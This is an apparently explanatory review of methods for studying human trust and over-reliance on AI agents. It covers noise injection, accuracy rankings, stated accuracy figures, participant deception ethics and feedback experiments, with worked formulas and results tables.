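An agent that is wrong half the time might make participants more wary than an ordinary chatbot would. Research on visual search and labelling gives some reason to expect this. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed an average of 51% of targets when only 10% of the items were targets. As targets became more common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

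If people look for an AI's mistakes in the same way, participants who get wrong advice half the time will catch a larger share of the mistakes than they would in ordinary use, and also reject more of the good advice. The experiment would then underestimate over-reliance and overestimate under-reliance.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct but limited evidence. In the study, 36 people did six programming tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it failed a visible check, and on two it passed the check but contained a hidden fault. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had fared, and fixed 51% in the last three. They may have become suspicious or just had more practice.

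Any extra vigilance after a visible failure seems to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall, participants did no better on hidden faults after a visible failure than before one. But if the pattern is real, frequent planted errors could keep people alert when a long run of good work would have made them less careful.

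Participants can only learn suspicion from errors they notice, so on hard questions without feedback they may not learn it at all.

### Why script the agent at all?

Scripting the AI's answers lets an experimenter show every participant the same errors. In the prediction and decision experiments on food, the AI made its errors at the same six points for everyone, from question 4 to question 23. With a live agent, one participant might see three errors and another none, which would make it hard to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of luck.

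Scripting also lets researchers separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of a hard question. Real agents tend to fail on difficult questions, where participants are also unsure, so comparing people's responses to right and wrong advice partly compares their responses to easy and hard questions. Bo and colleagues avoided this by randomly pairing each question with good or bad advice, which would be impossible with an agent left to make its own mistakes.

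These are strong reasons to use scripted agents to compare two explanations or displays, but weaker reasons to believe that a measured rate of over-reliance, such as 40%, would hold outside the laboratory. The fraud study suggests that even the results of comparisons can change under more realistic conditions, so important comparisons need to be repeated under those conditions. Researchers can sometimes do this with cases whose correct answers are already known, as in the fraud study, where analysts worked on past purchases.

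### A quiz tournament with real agents

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, also used real agents and questions with known answers. They ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents built by entrants in an open competition. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so their trustworthiness varied without scripting. Players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to judge them by their play.

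Before each round, every team picked two agents. At the in-person tournament, the order in which teams picked the agents correlated at 0.76 with the points those agents earned. Online, the correlation was 0.57, which could be due to chance, since each tournament had only eight agents.

The first type of question tested delegation. Any player or agent could interrupt to answer, but a wrong interruption lost the team five points and barred all its members from answering that question. Teams that didn't want to take that risk could mute an agent for the rest of the game. One agent made an error that few experimenters would have thought of planting. When the question had so far mentioned only a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, the agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

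Gor and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could estimate the best moment to mute each agent. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and those eight got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed. Only 9% of the decisions to mute came at the best moment, and 73% came too late.

The second type of question followed the two-step version, with suggestions from both agents. Teams' accuracy rose from 43% to 82%. Teams rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7% of the time) or failed to take a correct suggestion when they needed it (3.9%). But when one agent happened to repeat the team's own mistake, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. An experimenter who scripts errors without considering what people get wrong could easily miss this effect.

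Teams in the tournament chose their agents and decided when to mute them, so the results can't establish what caused trust to rise or fall. The agents' mistakes were real, but they were probably more common than in ordinary use because the question writers had set out to exploit known weaknesses of AI. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind current ones, so a new tournament would probably need harder questions to produce as many mistakes.

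## How can an agent's reliability be varied without an answer key?

Experimenters can make an agent worse without an answer key, although they need one to score each piece of advice. For example, an agent might predict whether each of 50 new restaurants will still be open in three years. Nobody can score its predictions today, but an experimenter could reverse some of them at random and see whether people trust the altered agent less. The experimenter could also use a second agent that did worse on past restaurants, or keep the same agent and tell some participants that it is unreliable.

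Miller requires a level of trustworthiness that is "known or estimated", so the experimenter doesn't need an exact figure. But each of these methods relies on an assumption instead of an answer key, and if that assumption is wrong, sensible participants can appear to have misjudged the agent.

### Adding random errors

According to Miller, it is easy to create a worse version of an agent by adding noise to its answers. Most other things stay the same, including the name and screen, so a more polished design can't explain why people trust one version more than the other.

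Miller's example is an experiment by Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), reported in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*. Thirty-two people supervised a swarm of drones on missions to find and collect targets. The swarm recommended whether to collect each possible target, based on what the drones had sensed. The researchers varied how reliable these recommendations were.

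Earlier experiments had disagreed about whether reliability affects reliance by way of trust. Hussein and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of reliability into a part that runs through trust and a part that doesn't. In its simplest form, let *a* be the effect of reliability on trust, *b* the effect of trust on reliance when reliability stays the same, and *c* the effect of reliability on reliance by any other route. Then:

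total effect of reliability on reliance = *ab* + *c*

Suppose the better swarm raises trust by 1 point on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of trust goes with 8 percentage points more reliance. If the better swarm raises reliance by 12 percentage points in total, 8 of those come from the increase in trust and 4 from the swarm's other effects.

Hussein and colleagues found that trust accounted for a significant part of the effect of the swarm's reliability on people's reliance, and concluded that trust helps to predict how much people will rely on a swarm. The evidence that reliability affected trust is stronger than the evidence that trust affected reliance. The researchers set the swarm's reliability themselves, so they could tell that it caused the change in trust. They couldn't set trust in the same way, so something else, such as tiredness, might have raised both a participant's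 trust rating and her reliance.

With the more reliable swarm, participants correctly accepted more recommendations but correctly rejected fewer. They seem to have become less watchful as they became more trusting. Researchers can detect this pattern only if they know which recommendations were right. The mediation analysis doesn't require an answer key, because it uses only the two levels of reliability, the trust questionnaires and a count of how often people relied on the swarm. An experimenter without a key could therefore repeat that part of the study, provided the noisy version was in fact worse.

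#### How much worse does noise make an agent?

Take questions with two possible answers. Let *p* be the agent's reliability, and let the experimenter reverse a share *e* of its answers, chosen at random. The agent will then be right wherever it was right and the experimenter left its answer alone, and wherever it was wrong and the experimenter reversed it:

new reliability = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *p* − *e*(2*p* − 1)

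If the restaurant agent answers correctly for 40 of the 50 restaurants, reversing 30% of its answers means reversing 15. On average, 12 of these were right and 3 were wrong, so the agent loses 12 correct answers and gains 3, which leaves it with 31 correct answers, or 62%.

The same amount of noise has very different effects on other agents:

| Original reliability | After reversing 30% of answers | Change |
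|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | −27 points |
| 80% | 62% | −18 points |
| 55% | 52% | −3 points |
| 40% | 46% | +6 points |

Noise moves an agent's reliability towards 50%, whether it starts above or below. Without a key, the experimenter doesn't know which row of the table applies. If participants trust both versions equally, they may have missed a drop of 18 points, or the drop may have been only 3 points, which nobody could be expected to notice. If the original agent was right only 40% of the time, participants who prefer the noisy version have chosen the better one, but the experimenter will conclude that their judgement is poor.

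An agent can do worse than a coin toss when the same mistaken assumption misleads it on many questions. For instance, it might predict that fashionable restaurants will last, when most of them close as soon as the fashion changes. Experimenters who look for hard or surprising questions make below-chance results more likely.

With more than two options, noise is less likely to correct a mistake by luck. If there are five options and the experimenter replaces 30% of the answers with one of the other four at random, an agent that was right 40% of the time falls to about 33%. In this case, noise raises accuracy only for agents that were right less than 20% of the time. But many agents answer in free text, which has no obvious alternative to swap in.

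#### What the experimenter does know

Even without a key, the formula limits how much reliability can change. Reversing 30% of the answers can't lower it by more than 30 percentage points. Reversing a quarter of them puts the agent's reliability halfway between its original level and 50%, whatever that level was. An experimenter could therefore make three versions of the agent, with none, a quarter and half of the answers reversed, and know that their reliabilities are evenly spaced, though not how large the gaps are.

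The version with half its answers reversed is especially useful because its expected reliability is 50% no matter how good the original agent was. If participants estimate that it is right 75% of the time, they are overestimating it, and the experimenter can tell this without knowing any correct answers. This is one of the few ways to detect too much trust, rather than a failure to tell two agents apart, without an answer key. It works only for questions that have a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet.

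These figures are averages, and a particular set of answers can be better or worse by luck. If the experimenter reverses 15 of the restaurant agent's 50 predictions, between 27 and 35 will be right in about 95% of cases. One participant's agent could therefore be right 54% of the time and another's 70%, and without a key nobody could tell which was which. The experimenter should choose new answers to reverse for each participant, so that the luck averages out instead of affecting everyone's results in the same way.

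Researchers can estimate the agent's original reliability from past cases with known answers. If the agent judged 40 of 50 past restaurants correctly, its true reliability on restaurants like those is probably between 67% and 89%. Reversing 30% of its answers would then lower its reliability by between 10 and 23 points. The size of the drop is uncertain, but the agent would become less reliable as long as new restaurants resemble the old ones.

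#### Errors the agent wouldn't make

Agents tend to make mistakes on hard questions, while random noise causes mistakes on easy and hard questions alike. An agent altered this way might predict that a restaurant with a queue outside every night will close. People are likely to notice such errors, so they may lose more trust in an agent that noise has reduced to 62% accuracy than in one that is naturally right 62% of the time.

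The experimenter could make the reversals look more natural by choosing only the answers that the agent was least sure of, but these reversals would change its reliability the least. If the agent's confidence reflects its accuracy at all, it is right only slightly more than half the time on those questions, and the table shows that noise has little effect on an agent with that accuracy.

Reversing an agent's answer can also make it contradict the agent's explanation. If the agent praises a restaurant's location and loyal customers and then predicts that it will close, even participants who know nothing about restaurants will see that something is wrong with the agent. The experimenter can have the agent write a new argument for the reversed answer, but participants are then responding to its skill at defending a position it didn't choose. An answer that the agent gave with 95% confidence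 also keeps that rating when reversed, so a participant who had sensibly learned to follow the agent when it was confident will do badly.

Reversing every answer changes reliability the most, turning an agent that is right 97% of the time into one that is right 3% of the time. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate. In users' trust, every version of the 97% classifier ranked above every version of the 76% one, which in turn ranked above every version of the 3% one. But an agent that is nearly always wrong is easy to recognise, so this is weak evidence that people would notice a drop from 80% to 62%. The study's behavioural measure also needed an answer key, because it counted how often participants changed their minds towards the classifier and away from the truth.

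### Borrowing a ranking from another task

To get natural errors, the experimenter can use two real agents, one of which did better on a test with known answers. For example, one agent might have judged 90% of the test restaurants correctly, and the other 70%. The experimenter gives each participant one of the agents, or both in turn, and measures which one people trust more on the new restaurants.

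This works only if the agent that does better on the test is also better on the new questions. That agent might have done better because it learned from its training data which old restaurants closed, which wouldn't help it with ones that opened last week. The test might also reward a skill that the new questions don't require. A ranking based on old restaurants in the same city is more likely to hold for the new questions than one based on a mathematics exam. A ranking is also more likely to hold if one agent beats the other by a wide margin on several different tests.

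A difference in accuracy between models can disappear completely, even on questions of the same kind. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) built four models to predict whether someone would want to see their speed date again. The models were right 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% of the time on 500 people whose answers the researchers knew. But all four made identical predictions on the 40 dates that experiment participants saw, so the 35-point gap between the best and worst models fell to zero. The researchers arranged this deliberately, so it isn't evidence that such gaps often disappear.

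#### Counting disagreements

Fortunately, an experimenter can look for this problem without a key. Let *d* be the share of two-option questions on which the agents give different answers. On the remaining questions they are either both right or both wrong, so these questions can't make one agent better than the other. Each time they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their reliabilities, then:

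−*d* ≤ *r*₁ − *r*₂ ≤ *d*

If the two agents disagree about 10 of the 50 restaurants, their reliability can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If they never disagree, participants have no difference to detect, and the experimenter should find other questions or agents.

The limit doesn't show which agent is better. To find out, the experimenter needs correct answers only for the questions on which the agents disagree. If the first agent is right on 8 of those 10 and the second on the other 2, the first is 12 percentage points more reliable over all 50. When experts could settle the questions with enough time, as in some medical cases, checking 10 answers instead of 50 saves a lot of work. It doesn't help with restaurants, because the experimenter would still have to wait three years for the answers.

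#### Two agents differ in more than accuracy

Different agents also write differently, and a stronger model may produce smoother explanations as well as better predictions. Participants may then prefer it for its prose. Wischnewski and colleagues warn that a system's reputation or human-like appearance can raise trust without making the system more reliable. If such features correlate with accuracy, participants who prefer an agent for its appeal will seem to have recognised its accuracy.

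The experimenter can reduce this problem by hiding the agents' names and showing their answers in the same plain format, but can't remove the agents' explanations when those are what the experiment is about, as they often are. If participants use both agents, asking them afterwards what difference they noticed also helps. Miller counts this as a small advantage of having each person use more than one agent. Someone who says the first agent "sounded more professional" is judging something other than its record.

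If people prefer the agent that did worse on the old restaurants, they may have misjudged the agents or noticed a weakness that the test missed, and the experimenter can't tell which. A preference for the agent that did better is easier to interpret, but it shows only that people ranked the agents correctly, not that they trusted each one the right amount.

### Telling participants how reliable the agent is

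The easiest method is to change only the agent's description. One group reads that the agent is right 60% of the time, and another reads that it is right 90% of the time. Both groups then get the same advice on the same questions, so differences in question difficulty or answer style can't affect the comparison.

Yin and colleagues used this method in the first of their three experiments, which is why they needed models that made identical predictions. Their 1,994 participants read about a speed dater and his or her date, predicted whether the speed dater would want to meet the date again, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of other speed daters. After 20 dates, everyone learned how often they and the model had been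 right so far, which for the model was always 80%.

Before this feedback, people who had read "90%" or "95%" switched to the model's answer more often than the rest. Those who had read "60%" or "70%" behaved much like those who had read no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback and only about 1.4% after it, although the later effect was still statistically significant. Participants' trust ratings for each half, which they gave at the end, showed the same pattern.

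#### Stated against observed accuracy

In the second experiment, with 757 people, the model's observed accuracy was either 55% or 100%. Participants who saw it get everything right still switched more often if the figure they had read was 90% than if it was 60%. Among those who saw it get only 55% right, the stated figure no longer had a detectable effect.

The third experiment varied both the stated and the observed accuracy. Its 1,042 participants read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, and then saw it get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions, so Yin and colleagues could compare how the groups responded to identical advice. People who had seen the model do well followed it more, whatever figure they had read. The stated figure also made a difference this time, even when the model had been right only 55% of the time, perhaps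 because 50% and 90% are further apart than the 60% and 90% used in the second experiment.

Stated accuracy thus has the most influence when people have no other information about an agent's reliability. People who ask an agent about new restaurants are often in this position, as is anyone in an experiment without feedback. Varying only the stated accuracy in such an experiment may produce a large effect that would shrink once people had seen how the agent performs.

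#### Disclosing that an advisor is bad

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people learn an agent's true accuracy. It used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. The language model GPT-4 picked the honest contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

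The researchers built three advisors from these transcripts. Each advised on five transcripts, and GPT-4 had been right about one of the five for the low-quality advisor, two for the medium-quality one and three for the high-quality one. The 545 participants first made their own guesses, then saw the AI's and could switch. About half of them learned how many of the five the AI had got right, and the others learned nothing about its accuracy. Participants earned $3 if their final guess was correct for one of the five transcripts, picked at random.

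| Advisor's accuracy | Switched, accuracy undisclosed | Switched, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

The percentages are shares of all transcripts, including those on which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. Disclosing an advisor's accuracy significantly reduced switching to the answers of the two worse advisors but made no significant difference for the best one. Participants who didn't know an advisor's accuracy expected it to get about three out of five right, whichever advisor they had. The best advisor did get about that many right, so its true accuracy was no surprise.

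Disclosure also prevented a loss of accuracy with the 20% advisor. People who didn't know how often it was right ended up 5 percentage points less accurate than they had been alone, while those who knew did about as well as before. An advisor that is right about one transcript in five does worse than guessing, so the informed participants had good reason never to switch to its answer, but they did so 14% of the time.

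The effect of disclosure is convincing because, for each advisor, both groups saw the same transcripts and the same advice. Comparisons between the advisors are less secure because the transcripts differed. On their own, people identified the honest contestant 28% of the time in the low-quality advisor's set, compared with 41% and 37% in the other two. People may be more willing to take advice when the transcripts are harder, whatever the advisor's quality. Bhattacharya and colleagues needed an answer key to build the advisors and to know which figures to disclose.

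#### A statement changes belief, not the agent

Varying only what people are told about an agent's reliability can't test whether their trust is warranted, because the agent's trustworthiness stays the same. The result shows that people respond to claims about reliability, but not that they would recognise an unreliable agent without being told, or that the explanations being tested help them do so.

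Participants may also interpret a stated accuracy in unexpected ways. In a study of fake hotel reviews, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) told participants that a classifier with 87% accuracy was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. People followed it only slightly less as the stated accuracy fell. Those told 50%, no better than a coin toss, still followed it more than people given no figure. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the classifier about 10% less, and no more than those given no figure.

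Wischnewski and colleagues describe a driving study in which information about a self-driving system's abilities and limits raised trust in both a more capable and a less capable system, although it led to fewer accidents with the less capable one. Giving people information may make a system seem more trustworthy, even when the information isn't flattering. A group that reads no reliability figure is therefore a poor neutral baseline, and it is better to compare groups that read the same wording with different figures.

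The experimenter should also check what people believed after reading the statement, since someone who reads "60%" may not expect the agent to be right 60% of the time. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make a stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding didn't necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately. Asking about beliefs can itself change what people do. Bhattacharya and colleagues had a smaller group estimate the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch, rather than afterwards, and this significantly changed how often people switched to the 20% advisor.

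#### Can participants guess what the experiment is about?

A participant who reads "this agent is 60% accurate" can easily guess that the researchers are testing whether the figure affects her. She might then follow the agent less because she thinks a good participant would, even if she trusts it just as much. This could happen with noise too, but she would first have to notice the errors. The figure was hard to miss in the study by Yin and colleagues, who repeated it alongside every prediction.

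Some evidence suggests that this wasn't the main reason for the speed-dating results. Half of the participants in the first experiment earned 10 cents for each correct prediction, so they could lose money by just playing along, but the stated figure affected them about as much as it affected the others. Its influence also faded once people had seen how the model performed. But 10 cents may be too little to stop someone from trying to be helpful.

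Giving each participant only one accuracy figure makes the study's purpose less obvious. People who see the same agent described first as 60% accurate and then as 90% accurate will very likely guess it. Wischnewski and colleagues note that experiments that put every participant through all the conditions tend to draw attention to whatever the researchers are varying. The experimenter can also mention the accuracy only once, among other facts about the agent, and ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about.

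### When the stated figure is false

Bhattacharya and colleagues gave participants true accuracy figures because they knew which answers were right. An experimenter without an answer key would have to invent a number to tell participants that the restaurant agent will judge 60% of the new restaurants correctly. If other participants read "90%" for the same agent and the same restaurants, at least one group has received false information.

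Yin and colleagues point out that their statements were "not a deception", because the models had achieved those scores on other speed daters. This is true, but someone who read "60%" would expect the model to get about 60% of her own questions right, and it got 80%. She may have rejected good advice as a result. Lai and Tan's lower figures were untrue. They say they don't recommend assisting people this way, and that they tried it to find out how such statements affect decisions.

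Lying to participants weakens their consent. A person who agrees to try out a forecasting tool hasn't agreed to let the researchers mislead her about how good it is. Researchers can partly remedy this by saying in the consent form that they may withhold or change some details until the end, so that people who object can leave. But this also gives those who stay a reason to doubt the reliability figure they're given, which makes the experiment less informative.

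In a debriefing, the researchers should explain which of their statements were false and why they made them, and let people withdraw their data. They should also compensate anyone who may have lost bonus money because of a false figure. Saying nothing about an agent's reliability can also cost participants money. In the lie-detection experiment, participants who didn't know they had the 20% advisor lost 5 percentage points of accuracy, or an average of 15 cents each with a $3 bonus.

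Debriefing matters more when the agent is a real product. Someone who reads that a familiar chatbot is 95% accurate on medical questions may go on believing it after the study, so it is safer to attach invented figures to an agent that participants will never use again. Even a careful debriefing is incomplete without an answer key, because the researchers can retract the invented figure but must admit that they don't know the true one.

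Changing the agent can also involve deception. If the experimenter reverses some of an agent's answers without saying so, participants believe they are seeing the agent's own work. Wischnewski and colleagues mention one experiment that used a cover story, telling participants that the system was based on a neural network. Misleading people about the source of an answer seems less serious than giving them a false accuracy figure, because the figure directly tells them how much to trust the answer. But deception about the source can still lead them into mistakes, and the debriefing should cover it.

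An experimenter can avoid lying by stating a true result from another task, such as "this agent was right about 40 of 50 restaurants from the past", and adding that nobody yet knows how the agent will do on the new restaurants. The experimenter can also tell participants about the noise without needing an answer key, because "We reversed 30% of this agent's answers at random" is true whatever the agent's original reliability. But participants would still have to guess how good the agent was to begin with, and the purpose of the experiment would be very obvious.

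The table sets out what each method leaves the experimenter to assume:

| | Adding noise | Ranking from another task | Stating a reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter controls | The share of answers reversed | Which agent each participant gets | The figure participants read |
| Does the agent change? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What stays unknown without a key | The original reliability, and so the size and direction of the change | Whether the better agent on the test is also better here | How reliable the agent is |
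| What else could affect trust | Odd errors, and explanations that don't fit the answers | Differences in style between the agents | Guesses about the purpose of the experiment |
| What a difference in trust shows | People respond to the added errors; if the agent was better than chance, their trust follows its reliability | People can tell the agents apart; if the ranking carries over, they rank them correctly | People respond to claims about reliability |

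## Can people recognise an unreliable agent if they never learn the correct answers?

If an experimenter reverses 30% of the restaurant agent's predictions and participants trust it as much as before, the participants may have had no way to notice the change. In that case, the experimenter doesn't learn whether they are willing to adjust their trust.

Researchers test whether people can recognise an unreliable agent by using questions with known answers and withholding those answers from participants. A second group learns the answers, which shows whether people adjust their trust when they can check the agent's answers.

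### Four conversations to build a record

Jones and colleagues made this comparison in their experiments with a persuasive chatbot. Each participant discussed with it five of the 30 questions they had already answered, mostly on physics, probability and logic. In the first four conversations, the chatbot established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

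In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, 128 students went through the same procedure without seeing the correct answers.

| Advisor's record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right 4 times out of 4 | 95% | 90% |
| Right 2 times out of 4 | 80% | 88% |
| Right 0 times out of 4 | 61% | 89% |

When people received feedback, an advisor with the best record was 34 percentage points more persuasive than one with the worst. Without feedback, an advisor that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

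In Experiment 1, similar students reacted strongly to the same records once they could see them. The result of Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, is therefore probably not evidence that people are indifferent to an advisor's reliability. It still matters in practice, because people who never find out that a chatbot has misled them may go on following it, even if they would have stopped had they known.

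#### Talking people out of a correct answer

The two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. The fifth question was also the one each student felt least sure about, which made them easy to persuade. Experiment 3 dealt with both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly decided which of 420 students would get feedback, and for the fifth question they chose the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. On average, students had been 95% sure of that answer, and the advisor argued that it was wrong.

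Half of the students had conversations as before. The others saw only a one-line hint, in which the AI named an answer and gave no reasons. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer:

| | Conversation, good record | Conversation, bad record | Hint, good record | Hint, bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% | 25% | 6% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% | 19% | 16% |

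The advisor's record again made a large difference with feedback but no clear difference without it. The bad advisor did slightly better than the good one in conversations without feedback, but this could easily be due to chance.

Everyone who switched in this experiment ended up with a wrong answer. But by Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, those who followed the good advisor after feedback had good reason to think it might be right again. It had just been right four times, including twice when they had been confident and wrong.

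Conversations were much more persuasive than hints, but feedback made people respond to the advisor's record with both. Jones and colleagues didn't find that the record affected switching significantly less with hints than with conversations. Students may simply have learned whether the advisor's answers were a good guide, without forming a relationship with it. If so, researchers who only want to study how people learn from feedback may not need a conversational chatbot.

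#### Is trust only ever lost?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. Students in Experiment 2 followed the advisor about 90% of the time, even though they had never seen its advice confirmed as correct. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) similarly found that human advisors' reputations formed quickly and were easier to lose than to gain.

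Experiment 3 suggests that trust can grow too. The good advisor persuaded 67% of students who saw that it had been right, compared with 38% of those who didn't see this. Experiment 2 left much less room for such an increase, because nearly everyone already followed the advisor on a question they knew little about. Detecting growing trust therefore requires questions on which people will sometimes resist the advice.

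### Spotting false claims but trusting their source

The students without feedback noticed some of the bad advisor's errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the always-right advisor persuaded students who disagreed with it 83% of the time, while the always-wrong one did so only 53% of the time. But on the fifth question, students followed the always-wrong advisor as readily as if it had never been wrong.

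The advisor sometimes revealed that its answer was wrong. Across all four experiments, the language models openly abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations where they had to argue for a false answer. They did so more than half the time on a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, when they had to claim that it would reach half its day-10 size on day 5 (the correct answer is day 9).

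Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. That would be reasonable after one disagreement, but over several it leads people to keep giving an unreliable advisor the benefit of the doubt.

#### Ratings that changed when behaviour didn't

At the end of the experiment, participants rated how often the advisor had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7:

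| Advisor's record | Error rating, with feedback | Error rating, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right 4 times out of 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Right 2 times out of 4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Right 0 times out of 4 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Without feedback, people could tell the always-right advisor from the other two, but not the half-right advisor from the always-wrong one. Their behaviour on the fifth question showed no difference across the three advisors.

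Participants may have been dimly aware of the errors, but not sure enough to act on them. Jones and colleagues also suggest that participants who had often refused to follow the advisor may instead have looked back on those refusals and inferred that it was often wrong.

The rating result is uncertain. In Experiment 3, error ratings depended on the advisor's record only when participants received feedback. Without feedback, participants rated the bad advisor as less persuasive and more deceptive after conversations but not after hints.

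### Do people judge human advisors differently?

In Experiment 4, the advisor was either the language model GPT-5 or another participant whom the researchers told which answer to defend. All 263 people receiving advice got feedback. The advisors were right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and were equally likely to be right or wrong on the fifth question.

Across all conversations, the AI got people to choose its answer 83% of the time, while human advisors did so 65% of the time. On the fifth question, a perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 55% to 90%. The human advisors' rate rose only from 45% to 51%, which could be due to chance.

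People gave human advisors little credit for being right, possibly because the advisors often knew little about the subject. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One argued that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A person who sees a correct answer backed by a bad argument may reasonably attribute it to luck.

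Everyone in this experiment had feedback, so it can't show whether people need feedback as much to judge a human as to judge an AI.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Earlier studies found that people could tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's study, participants guessed the years of historical events and then saw an advisor's guess and a range around it. Jones and colleagues describe how these participants may have judged the advisors. Someone who knows roughly when the US constitution was signed will see that 1450 is absurd, while a guess of 1778 might help her remember the date. A range of 900 years would show that the advisor knew little about the date.

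Wrong answers are less obvious when a question has only two options. If an agent says that New York lies further north than Rome, it is wrong, but the answer isn't ridiculous. Participants can still compare the agent's answers with their own, which may tell them something about its reliability.

Let *p* be the participant's own accuracy and *r* the agent's reliability. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

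agreement = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*r*

The factor 2*p* − 1 is the share of a difference in reliability that the participant sees as a difference in agreement. It depends on how much she knows:

| Participant's accuracy | Agreement with a 60% agent | Agreement with a 90% agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 52% | 58% | 6 points |
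| 70% | 54% | 66% | 12 points |
| 90% | 58% | 82% | 24 points |

This is a problem for the restaurant experiment. Reversing 30% of the agent's answers lowers its reliability from 80% to 62%, but a participant who is right 60% of the time would agree with the original agent on 28 of the 50 restaurants and with the altered one on about 26. She could hardly be expected to notice that difference, so it would be unfair to call her careless if her trust didn't change.

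#### Using one's own confidence

People can better judge an agent's reliability from how often it agrees with them if they also consider how sure they are of their own answers. Someone who is right 60% of the time overall may be right 90% of the time when she feels certain. If the agent contradicts her when she feels certain, it is probably wrong, but she learns very little about its reliability from disagreements on questions where she is guessing.

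Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use the term "agreement-in-confidence heuristic" for judging an advisor by how often they agree with you, weighted by how confident you are. If a participant is 80% sure of her answer and an advisor disagrees, she should put the chance that the advisor is right at 20%. If she is only 55% sure, she should put it at 45% and lower her opinion of the advisor much less. A person who only counted agreements would treat both cases alike.

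One experiment tested this with a simple visual task. Two boxes of dots appeared for about a sixth of a second, and participants had to say which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty until each participant was right about 71% of the time. Advice came from four virtual advisors, each with a photograph and a recorded voice. Two were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. After hearing an advisor, participants could revise their answer and their confidence in it.

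Half of the 46 participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers. Those without feedback still changed their confidence more in response to the accurate advisors. They also rated the accurate advisors as more trustworthy, but this difference could have been due to chance. The experiment suggests that people can learn something about an advisor's accuracy without feedback, but with only 23 people in each group, it can't establish that feedback made no difference.

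They also had far more opportunity to learn than Jones and colleagues' students. Each advisor appeared 100 times, and by the formula above, participants would have agreed with an 80% advisor about 63 times and with a 60% advisor about 54 times. Participants may notice nine extra agreements over 100 encounters, but the students could not have noticed the same difference in agreement rates over four conversations.

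### How Jones and colleagues removed the cue

Jones and colleagues also made sure that agreement couldn't help. They chose the four opening questions so that each participant had been confident about all of them, but right on two and wrong on two. The advisor then agreed with her twice and disagreed twice, whatever its record:

| | When she was right (2 questions) | When she was wrong (2 questions) | Total agreements |
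|---|---|---|---|
| Always-right advisor | Agrees | Disagrees | 2 |
| Always-wrong advisor | Disagrees | Agrees | 2 |

To the participant, the two records looked identical. She could tell them apart only by the quality of the arguments or by learning the correct answers. This is the case in the first row of the earlier table, where *p* is 50% and agreement is uninformative.

The arrangement makes it easier to isolate the effect of feedback, but it also understates how well people without feedback can recognise an unreliable agent in everyday life. A nurse who asks a chatbot about medicines she handles daily will be right nearly every time she feels sure. An agent that was always wrong would constantly contradict her, and she would soon stop using it.

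It is less clear how much the arrangement mattered in this study. Jones and colleagues had picked questions that people find misleading, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If the researchers had left agreement to chance, an always-right advisor would have agreed with about 55% of those confident answers and an always-wrong one with about 45%. Over four conversations, the two would have differed by less than half an agreement on average, so participants would probably still have struggled to tell them apart.

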